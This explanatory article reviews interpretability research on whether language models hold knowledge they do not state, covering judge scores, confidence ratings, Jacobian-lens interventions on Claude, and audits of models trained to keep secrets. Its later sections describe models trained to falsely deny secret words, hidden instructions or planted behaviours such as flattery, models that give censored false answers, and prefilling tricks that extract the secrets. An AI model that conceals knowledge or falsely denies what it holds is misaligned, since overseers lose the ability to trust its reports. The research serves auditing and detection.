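In one combination, Gulati and Wunder couldn't establish any difference in AUC, but the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. AUC summarises performance over every amount of review, from none of the solutions to all of them, so it can obscure an advantage among the few lowest-scoring solutions. However, the probes' AUCs fell when the researchers applied them to the other dataset, where some technical settings also differed. The probes had learned something useful about errors on particular problems, but not a general measure of correctness.

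The study by Villuri and colleagues is also a preprint that uses only synthetic tasks in English, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The results are a good reason to check the margin before claiming that knowledge is hidden, but they don't show how much of the gap would remain for ordinary factual questions or much larger models.

### Finer scores behind the same rating

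Ratings lose information in a similar way. A language model acting as a judge may give two essays 4 out of 5 because 4 is the most likely rating for both, even though it gives the other ratings different probabilities. Suppose the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25 for the first essay, and 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 for the second. The expected score multiplies each rating by its probability and adds the results:

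First essay: (3 × 0.05) + (4 × 0.70) + (5 × 0.25) = 4.2

Second essay: (3 × 0.25) + (4 × 0.70) + (5 × 0.05) = 3.8

These scores come from the same probabilities that produced the original 4s, unlike a "3.8" that the model gives when asked to be more exact. The difference between the essays therefore already affected those probabilities when the model rated them. Researchers have to compare the finer scores with independent judgements to find out whether that difference reflects quality.

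In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the expected value of a model's judgement with its most likely judgement, using pairs of responses for which human preferences had already identified the better one. The expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across different judges, prompts and sets of questions.

Their analysis of ties is closest to the example of the two essays. On a nine-point scale, the most likely scores were tied for 17 percent of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. Among these ties, the better response had the higher expected score 72 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that equal ratings often hide a real distinction, though the worse response still had the higher expected score in more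 than a quarter of the ties.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit for most of the judges they tested in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. On ten sets of paired responses labeled with preferences from people or GPT-4, expected scores raised average accuracy from 76 to 80 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74 to 80 percent for Phi-4. But when they compared scores with individual ratings instead of preferences between pairs, expected scores did no better on average for either model. The extra detail seems to help mainly by separating responses that would otherwise tie.

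Using expected scores reduced Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74 to 64 percent. A probe on its hidden states reached 78 percent, but Girrbach and colleagues matched that by asking the model whether each response was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. The information was therefore available in the output probabilities, but asking for a rating out of ten was a poor way to get it.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested six small judges on tasks including summaries, dialogue and translation. Expected scores usually correlated better with human ratings than the most likely scores did. Each of the five rating scales they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset. They caution that they haven't shown the underlying probabilities to be calibrated. If a judge assigns a 25 percent probability to a rating of 5, that rating won't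 necessarily be right one time in four, so an expected score of 4.2 may help to rank an essay without accurately measuring its quality.

A bias towards certain numbers can distort expected scores too. Some judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale, as Qwen3-235B's did when it rated maths solutions out of ten in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026). If a bias towards 4 made its odds against every other rating five times higher for both essays, their expected scores would move from 4.2 and 3.8 to about 4.05 and 3.95. The first essay would still rank higher, but the difference would shrink by about three quarters. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses expected scores as its standard measure and tests a correction for bias in them.

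Breaking a tie is useful only if the finer score reflects quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that adjusting judges' scores with additional variables could break ties, but the resulting order did not follow quality. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can't separate tied responses.

Written reasoning can also remove the differences that expected scores depend on. Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge to explain itself before scoring made its probabilities more concentrated. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on one benchmark. Expected scores gave better results without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. A judge that has written that an essay deserves a 4 will give that rating a very high probability, so its probabilities may no longer show that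 it could easily have argued for a 5.

### Confidence that clusters on a few numbers

Models also tend to repeat a few numbers when asked how confident they are. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 percent of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68 percent of cases, but only 79 percent of those answers were correct.

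These ratings still separated correct answers from incorrect ones to some extent, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.88. But many of Gemini's wrong answers got a rating of 100, so that rating can't distinguish them from the correct answers that also got 100.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, used token probabilities to recover finer confidence ratings. If a model states "95" but gives the first digit an 80 percent chance of being 9 and a 20 percent chance of being 8, the expected first digit is 8.8. If the second digit is certain to be 5, the adjusted confidence is 88 + 5, or 93. This approximation treats the digits as independent.

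When Qwen3-32B classified short film reviews as positive or negative, it stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half were exactly 95. The adjustment produced 630 different values. To get at least 98 percent accuracy on the remaining answers, a user would have to discard 39.7 percent of all answers with the original values, but only 28.1 percent with the adjusted ones. Yet across four datasets, the average AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the added precision did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

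Asking a model to rate its confidence on a finer scale can make the ratings less useful. Dai and Wang compared rating scales using a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, given the model's performance on the task. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on this measure when it rated its confidence from 0 to 20, and 0.92 when it used the usual range of 0 to 100. Every other model they tested also scored higher with the 0 to 20 scale.

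## Whether unstated content helped produce the answer

When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may answer "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. Researchers could use a probe to check whether the model's hidden states contain "Texas" before it answers, but finding it there wouldn't show that "Texas" helped produce "Austin". To establish that, they have to change the hidden states and see how the answer changes.

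### Information a model has but doesn't use

A hidden state can contain information that no later computation uses. For example, if the margin between YES and NO doesn't depend on the day of the month, a probe could recover the day perfectly from the hidden state, but changing the day would never change the answer.

Models also retrieve facts before the text shows whether those facts are needed. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of invited reviews of an Anthropic study. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves both basketball and Chicago. If the sentence is about his sport, Chicago doesn't affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it. Similarly, "August 4" could be active as soon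 as a model reads Obama's name and have no effect on the answer "1961".

One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) developed an early method of this kind in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's hidden states so that a linear probe could no longer detect it, then measured how much the model's word predictions changed. Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of how much removing a property changed those predictions.

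A model may do worse after researchers remove information because it needed that information, or because they damaged something else. Replacing the information is a sharper test because researchers can predict a particular new answer. If a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento", which accidental damage is unlikely to do. Emneby and colleagues' birth-year replacements relied on the same logic.

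### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with Texas, suppressed them, and activated the patterns for California instead. The model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

The change to "Sacramento" is good evidence that the model used its representation of the state to find the capital. If the model had memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or had represented Texas only as a by-product that nothing else used, the replacement should have left the answer at "Austin".

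Replacing the model's representation of Texas gives much better evidence that the fact was active than a follow-up question could, because the model would name Texas in reply whether the fact had been active or only stored. The researchers made the replacement before the model produced "Austin", so the model must already have represented Texas.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Lindsey and colleagues had to work out which patterns mattered for a given prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a more general tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to output, immediately or later. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

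Suppose researchers slightly change the hidden state h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that position and every later one. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final state changes for a small change in each number of h. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and 1,000 varied texts:

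J_ℓ = average of (change in final hidden state at t′) / (change in h at t), for all t′ ≥ t.

To read a hidden state, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalises the result, and applies the model's usual conversion from final hidden states to logits. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

The averaging matters because a hidden state can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one text. A direction that makes "spider" more likely across many unrelated texts is a better candidate for a general representation of spiders.

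The lens also gives each token its own direction in the space of hidden states, which allows researchers to swap one concept for another. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are perpendicular and have length 1, and a hidden state measures 3 along the first and 0.2 along the second. After the swap it measures 0.2 along "spider" and 3 along "ant", and everything else stays the same. (Real lens directions overlap, so the researchers solve for the two amounts together.)

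Only about 25 lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of a hidden state that a small set of these directions can reproduce. This component accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in hidden states.

### Reporting a choice

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before Claude gave it as the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

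This shows that the answer depended on the lens direction, but not that Claude had chosen soccer when the prompt first told it to think of a sport. The readout came from the token immediately before the answer, when a model that hadn't chosen earlier would also be settling on a word. The researchers made the swap at every position, so its effect doesn't show when Claude chose soccer either.

In a second experiment, researchers told Claude that they might have injected a thought into its internal activity, and asked it to report any thought it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" while Claude was processing the question, it later reported lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. But when they injected nothing and began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely continuation was "elephant", which had already appeared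 in the lens while Claude was reading the question. The report therefore reflected something in the model's internal activity, even though the claim about an injected thought was false.

### Silent intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from effects on output, so it is unsurprising that the lens predicts what a model will report. It is more informative to ask whether models also use these directions for steps they never output.

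Claude completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps made the predicted new answer the most likely one in 70 percent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

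These swaps might have worked because the direction for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", in which case the researchers were partly swapping the answers. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly at different layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the answers, which suggests the model used "spider" before it had computed "8".

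Nanda considers a related explanation for how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" The model could work out in parallel that the answer should be French and that it should be a capital city, then combine the two to get Paris without first identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should be about equally effective at the same layers. Nanda thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely for Claude. But the two swaps were comparably effective on some of the prompts he examined in an open Qwen model, so the case for a separate intermediate step is weaker there.

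Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space component mattered more than the rest of a concept's representation. For the reporting task, they extracted each concept's representation from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by its name. For the two-step questions, they averaged hidden states from different prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. They split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. The reporting column below shows how often the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and the reasoning column shows how often the new answer ranked first.

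| What the researchers swapped | Reporting a choice | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the reporting representations and 10 to 15 percent in the reasoning representations. This is strong evidence against judging a representation's importance by its size or by how easily a probe can detect it. The last row also shows that the remainder affected reasoning mostly because later layers used it to rebuild the concept in the J-space.

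Other swaps affected planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude completed a couplet with "the coming fight". "Fight" was already in the lens at the start of the second line, before Claude had written any of it. When the researchers swapped it for "light", Claude wrote "morning light", so the swap changed both the rhyme and the word before it.

Some of the published examples make the method look more reliable than it is. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping France for China changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. In the full study, such swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly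 for number words, which may mean that the model does simple arithmetic elsewhere or that the lens represents numbers badly.

### What removal leaves intact

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words Claude was already likely to output next, so that they wouldn't just delete the answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage about as well as before.

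They interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning, which needs the J-space, and automatic processing, which doesn't. The results only partly fit this interpretation, because performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that models answer in their own words, fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, although many such questions seem to require only one fact. Claude may need the J-space to produce any answer that the question doesn't supply, whether or not it has to reason. That would also explain why performance on multiple-choice questions held up, since the model only has to recognise the answer.

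### Content that models use but don't report

A model can also use information without holding it in a form it can report. When a text has lines of roughly equal width, models count the characters in each line to decide where to break the next one. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude such a passage and asked it to continue. Claude broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change the line break.

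When they instead asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions and Claude answered "46". The same swap now changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, so that Claude never had to output a number, the swap changed its answer from "F", for forty-six, to "S". Results were similar across 11 passages.

The line length was active in all three tasks, but the lens detected it only when Claude had to report the number or do something new with it. So when a model correctly answers a follow-up question about a distinction, it may have used that distinction in its earlier answer, even if it first put it into words when asked. A model's inability to report a distinction is weak evidence that the distinction played no part in its earlier answer.

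The researchers found a similar division with languages. They gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states while it processed the question. Claude said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in each task, so the researchers could not have told from the readout alone which tasks depended on that representation.

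A word can also appear in the lens without being a specific thought. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After a few more animals, nearly all 80 words in the list's category appeared, including ones Claude had not yet read. If "August" appeared in the lens after Obama's name, a researcher would need to check that "July" and "May" did not appear just as strongly.

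### Objections and replications

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe makes information in the brain available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop a leading version of that theory, call the finding a landmark but object to several parts of the analogy.

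Dehaene and Naccache's first objection was that the study had not demonstrated ignition, in which information is supposed to enter the brain's workspace suddenly and more or less completely once it crosses a threshold. In response, the Anthropic team blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state roughly tracked the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it usually settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a quick, all-or-none transition but still consider ignition incompletely demonstrated.

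They also thought that 25 active concepts was too many, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory. In further tests with lists of unrelated words, about six of the words Claude had read were present at a time across the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. Whether or not this limit resembles the human one, it matters for hidden knowledge because a model might have many facts about Obama in its hidden states but probably can't have them all ready to report at once.

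The J-space still differs from the brain's workspace, which is thought to rely on specialised neurons and on signals that loop back repeatedly. The J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model, and information moves through the layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the model's reading of its own output, may partly make up for the lack of loops. These differences affect the comparison with the brain but don't undermine the evidence that Claude used "spider" to reach "8".

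Anthropic ran the main experiments on its own proprietary models, so a more pressing concern is whether the results hold for models that outsiders can inspect. Nanda reports that he independently replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling, but he is not convinced of every detail and suspects some may not generalise to other models.

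Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, applied the published lens to the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top lens readout was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24 of 34, before words such as "legs" replaced it. This supports the claim that the lens can find unstated concepts in small models. The article didn't swap or remove anything in Gemma, so it provides no evidence that the model used these concepts.

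### How many steps fit before an answer

A model uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If each step in a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the steps must happen in successively later layers. This limits how many such steps a model can complete without writing anything down.

Gurnee and colleagues observed such a chain when they gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first intermediate result, 21, ranked first in the lens's output about 71 percent of the way through the model. The second, 42, ranked first at about 79 percent, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. Separate interventions confirmed that the model used these results at the depths where they appeared in the lens.

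Such chains are short in the examples so far. Nanda says leading models can do, for example, two or three steps of arithmetic in one pass through their layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude could hold two concepts in its J-space at once, but had difficulty solving a multi-step sum while holding another concept. Removing the active lens directions harmed its performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the J-space.

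A model can take two or three unstated steps to reach a one-word answer. If it answers immediately and later produces a ten-step argument, it probably constructed much of the argument after answering. Even a short explanation may not match the original computation, as Dehaene and Naccache note when discussing earlier research on how models add.

### Side effects and alternative routes

Nanda points out that lens directions are only approximate, so removing one may leave part of the concept in place. A stronger intervention can compensate, but it also magnifies any error in the direction and so can change more than researchers intend. The gain from 76 to 101 successful swaps at double strength is therefore slightly weaker evidence than the original 76, because the stronger intervention moves the hidden state further from anything the model would normally compute.

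A standard check is to make an equally large change in a random direction. If that does as much harm, the original result is weak evidence about the concept. Another check is whether the model still performs well on unrelated tasks, as Claude did on sentiment classification after its active lens directions were removed.

The effect of removing a representation can also depend on which layers researchers remove it from. In a test that Dehaene and Naccache describe, Claude read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to either name the country or name a different one. Removing "France" from the later layers of the workspace made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the early layers had almost no effect when Claude was asked to name the country, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it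 was supposed to name a different one. A researcher who tested only the early layers on the naming task might have concluded that Claude wasn't using the representation there.

An unchanged answer is especially hard to interpret because the model may have another way of reaching it. Lindsey and colleagues found a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. Suppose the Texas route adds 3 to the margin between "Austin" and its nearest rival, and the direct route adds 2. Removing Texas reduces the margin from 5 to 2, and the model still answers "Austin". Someone who sees only the answer would conclude that Texas played no part, even though it supplied more than half of the margin. If "Austin" and its rival were the only options, the probability of "Austin" would have fallen from about 99 to 88 percent. Researchers should therefore record the margin as well as the answer.

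## Tests on models known to hold a secret

Probes and interventions can suggest that a model has information it didn't state, but researchers seldom have an independent record of what it knew. They can create one by training a model to use a particular fact without ever stating it. They then check whether a given method recovers the fact. A method that misses a planted fact is less credible when it finds nothing in an ordinary model.

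Planting a secret also avoids the main difficulty with the guessing games, in which a chatbot that said it was thinking of a number may never have chosen one. A secret trained into the model's weights is the same in every conversation.

### The Taboo model

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying it. Each version was trained to give hints about a different common noun. The noun never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so each model had to infer it from the hints. The models were also trained to reject every guess, including the right one. When the "smile" model answers no to "Is it smile?", researchers therefore know that the denial is false. They couldn't establish this for the models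 that denied every number.

The table shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten attempts, and how often individual attempts succeeded.

| Method | Found in ten attempts | Individual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| More elaborate requests | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Beginning the model's reply for it, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Beginning the model's reply for it, after several rounds | 70% | 57.5% |
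| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top word | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five words | 55% | 35% |

The model that guessed from the hints had no access to the Taboo models' internals. Its success confirms that the Taboo models were using their secret words to write the hints, since the hints would otherwise have suggested different words. But as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge, the method probably wouldn't work on a model that was concealing an objective, because such a model wouldn't give clues.

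Writing the start of the model's reply for it worked far better after a few rounds of play. The earlier hints may have activated the secret word inside the model, or they may just have narrowed down which word should come next.

The results for the top five words look better than they are because taking five words from each of ten responses gives up to 50 candidates, while the model that read the hints made only ten guesses.

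### How the internal tools supply clues

The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the conversion to word scores that the model normally uses only after its last layer. Unlike the Jacobian lens, it doesn't first estimate how the hidden state would affect later layers. In the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" peaked at around layers 30 to 37 while the model was writing a hint that didn't contain the word. Cywiński and colleagues therefore averaged each word's probability at layer 32 across the response and took the most probable word that the model hadn't written.

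A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The one used on the Taboo models had about 16,000 features. Many such features correspond to recognisable concepts, and one associated with "smile" was strongly active at several points in that model's hint.

The most active features are often uninformative because they are active on almost any text. In a follow-up study, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, corrected for this by giving each feature the score

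score = average activation × log(1/d),

where d measures how often the feature is active in ordinary text. A feature active on one token in 10 gets a multiplier of about 2.3, and one active on one token in 10,000 gets about 9.2. With equal activation, the rarer feature scores four times as high.

Someone still has to interpret the output. In one example from a model whose secret was "gold", the logit lens ranked "gold" first and "sorry" second. The top 100 entries also included "medal", "silver" and translations of "gold" into many languages. The autoencoder's features included several for gold, but also one for platinum and one for yellow fever. Picking out "gold" from such lists is easy when you know that the secret is a single word.

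### Three kinds of secret and an auditor

The follow-up study used three kinds of secret. New Taboo models concealed the word "gold", "moon" or "flag". Other versions of Gemma learned to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. When a question about daily iron intake didn't mention gender, for example, the researchers trained the version that assumed a woman to recommend 18 mg and the one that assumed a man to recommend 8 mg. A version of Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow an instruction hidden in the prompt, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, without revealing the instruction. The instruction was in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

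Cywiński and colleagues first checked that training had worked. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did much better than the originals and about as well as an original model that had been told the secret.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given a single exchange and the output of one method. It had one guess for a word or gender and five for an instruction. Another model rated how close the best of the five guesses was to the real instruction. The last column below therefore gives average similarity scores, while the other two give the percentage of correct guesses. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, and the second is for direct demands to reveal the secret.

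| What the auditor saw | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42.1 / 1.1 | 51.8 / 50.5 | 23.7 / 13.4 |
| With logit lens words | 84.0 / 4.1 | 68.2 / 66.2 | 18.5 / 21.4 |
| With words whose vectors were closest to the hidden state | 85.1 / 2.8 | 55.7 / 57.9 | 48.8 / 52.2 |
| With descriptions of autoencoder features | 62.4 / 1.4 | 85.4 / 87.0 | 19.9 / 26.3 |
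| With words linked to autoencoder features | 84.7 / 2.9 | 57.6 / 60.7 | 35.0 / 42.5 |
| With a reply the researchers had begun | – / 4.3 | – / 95.5 | – / 95.9 |
| With the user's next message, written by the model | – / 7.2 | – / 97.7 | – / 96.8 |

The last two methods use only the model's output, and on direct demands they beat every internal method for all three secrets. The last one is based on the idea that a model may learn secrecy as part of its role as an assistant, and so not apply it when writing the user's side of the conversation. Adding noise to the hidden states, raising the temperature and filling the prompt with examples of an assistant revealing secrets all helped little.

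In the first version of the paper, internal methods worked best for one of the three secrets. The current version uses models trained on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material, because a small, narrow dataset can leave artificial traces in hidden states that make internal methods look unrealistically effective.

The new ranking means little for the Taboo models, since even the best method failed on more than nine in ten direct demands. When the researchers began the reply for them, these models rarely refused, but they usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". They were much more likely to give the right word in another language. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that training suppressed the English word but left the concept intact.

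The researchers also gave the auditor the same kinds of internal clues from the original models, before they were trained to keep secrets. With these clues, the auditor's accuracy at guessing the secret word on ordinary requests fell from 42.1 percent to between 8.9 and 29.9 percent. The useful clues must therefore have come from the secret-keeping training, rather than from something Gemma always represents when a user asks for a hint.

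Cywiński and colleagues conclude that words are more useful clues than feature descriptions for all three secrets. But for gender, the auditor scored 85 percent on ordinary requests with descriptions and only 68 percent with the best list of words. However, the auditor also had extra help with the descriptions, because a preliminary step removed those unrelated to gender.

### When a refusal leaves the secret inactive

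Using words from the logit lens, the auditor identified 84 percent of the Taboo secrets when the model gave a hint but only 4 percent when someone demanded the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model must use its secret to compose a hint but can refuse a demand without retrieving the secret. On their account, a secret such as "gold" is active when the model gives a hint but usually only stored when it refuses.

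The researchers read the hidden states at the markers that open the model's reply, so in the successful cases the word was active before the model wrote any of the hint. But after a refusal, an internal search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no secret, because the model may not have been using the secret at the point searched.

The fall from 84 to 4 percent probably exaggerates how often the word disappears. After an ordinary request, the auditor also saw the hint, and a hint that mentions alchemists makes "gold" easier to choose from a list of 100 words. After a refusal, the auditor has nothing to compare with the list.

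Results for the user's gender were about the same for ordinary requests and direct demands. For these models, the researchers read the hidden states at words such as "my" in the user's message, where the model would be expected to represent the user's gender regardless of its reply. An auditor who reads the hidden states at the wrong point in a conversation could miss a distinction present elsewhere in it.

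### Knowledge that developers trained models to suppress

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied concealment already present in models, rather than planted by researchers. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions on these topics or give false answers, but occasionally they answer correctly.

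Many of these answers contain specific details that would be hard to guess, such as the Goddess of Democracy as a symbol of the 1989 protests. This is fairly good evidence that the models have stored at least some of the facts they usually deny or omit. A single correct answer can still be a lucky guess, as with a birthday.

Casademunt and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts. They took the facts from answers by GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, and checked them with another model. They sampled ten responses to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the responses stated it more often than they contradicted it.

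The smaller Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, initially revealed 26 percent of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73 percent. The training data contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the additional facts must have already been in the model. The strongest prompt-only methods also made three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, more truthful, but no method eliminated false answers.

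Some methods seem to have worked by disrupting the censorship, whether or not they encouraged honesty. Training on ordinary chat also made the models more truthful, as did filling the prompt with random, unrelated exchanges. These results show that the models had stored the facts, but not that the facts were active when the models gave false answers.

Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on identical statements placed after instructions to be either accurate or inaccurate, then used it to classify the censored models' answers. For the smaller model, the probe did nearly as well as asking the model to judge the answer. They take this as evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true.

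This is weaker than evidence that the model was representing the suppressed fact. When a model denies that a policy affected Uyghur schools, it might represent that the denial is false without representing what the policy did. The false answers may also share a stock official tone, which the probe could detect without any information about whether the answers are true.

The models also judged their own answers well when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. Their accuracy was close to that of GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers treated as an upper bound. However, the models judged the answers in a new prompt, so they could have retrieved the relevant facts only while judging.

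### Planted and natural concealment

Researchers know that a Taboo model has learned its secret word, because its hints depend on that word. In the censorship study, they know that the 1,500 facts are accurate, but not whether Qwen3 learned them all. The smaller model still failed to reveal 27 percent of the facts after honesty training, and it may have been suppressing those facts or may never have learned them. The study therefore gives a better estimate of the minimum a model knows than of how much it is hiding.

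The ranking of methods also depends partly on the choice of questions. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew both true and false answers over ones that the models always refused. They expect that a method designed to remove refusals would easily do best on questions that are always refused.

Some methods that worked on planted secrets failed on censored knowledge. Having the model write the user's next message was the best method for all three planted secrets, but it made both Qwen3 models less truthful than they were with no intervention. The larger model typically wrote a question as the user and then answered it with the usual censored response. Sparse autoencoders helped little, because most of the features they found reflected the words in the text, not what the model had left out. Writing the start of the model's reply for it worked more reliably and increased the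 number of true facts revealed.

One reason for such differences is that planted secrets can be unusually easy to detect. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared hidden states before and after narrow training in 33 models, including six Taboo models. They used the first few words of random web text unrelated to the training. The average difference in hidden states still pointed to the training material. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, it yielded words such as "culinary".

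An AI agent with these clues was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, but sometimes made the models learn the intended material less well.

These traces make it harder to tell stored distinctions from active ones. A narrowly trained model may show signs of its secret in every conversation, whereas an ordinary model that has stored Obama's birthday is unlikely to represent August 4 while processing text about baking. A method that finds a planted secret in unrelated text may therefore be detecting the effects of narrow training, and may fail to find a fact that the model learned along with millions of others.

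In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that the way researchers plant a secret also affects which tools work. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B by training each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, into the model in four different ways. An investigating model could question each version and then make ten guesses about its behaviour.

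The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which generated many varied passages for the target model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 percent. Its success rate was over 80 percent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned from example conversations, and they largely disappeared when the researchers also used the stronger of two methods to train the models not to confess.

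The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model, although tools that describe activations in words did somewhat better. These models hid behaviours rather than single facts, so the results don't contradict the successes with "gold", but they suggest that those successes depended partly on the secret being a single word.

### When there may be no secret

The auditors in all these planted-secret tests knew there was a secret to find. The auditor in the Taboo experiment also had to name a word in every trial, so it would have reported a secret word even for an ordinary model. The test measures how well an auditor identifies a secret it knows exists, but not how often it reports one in a model that has none.

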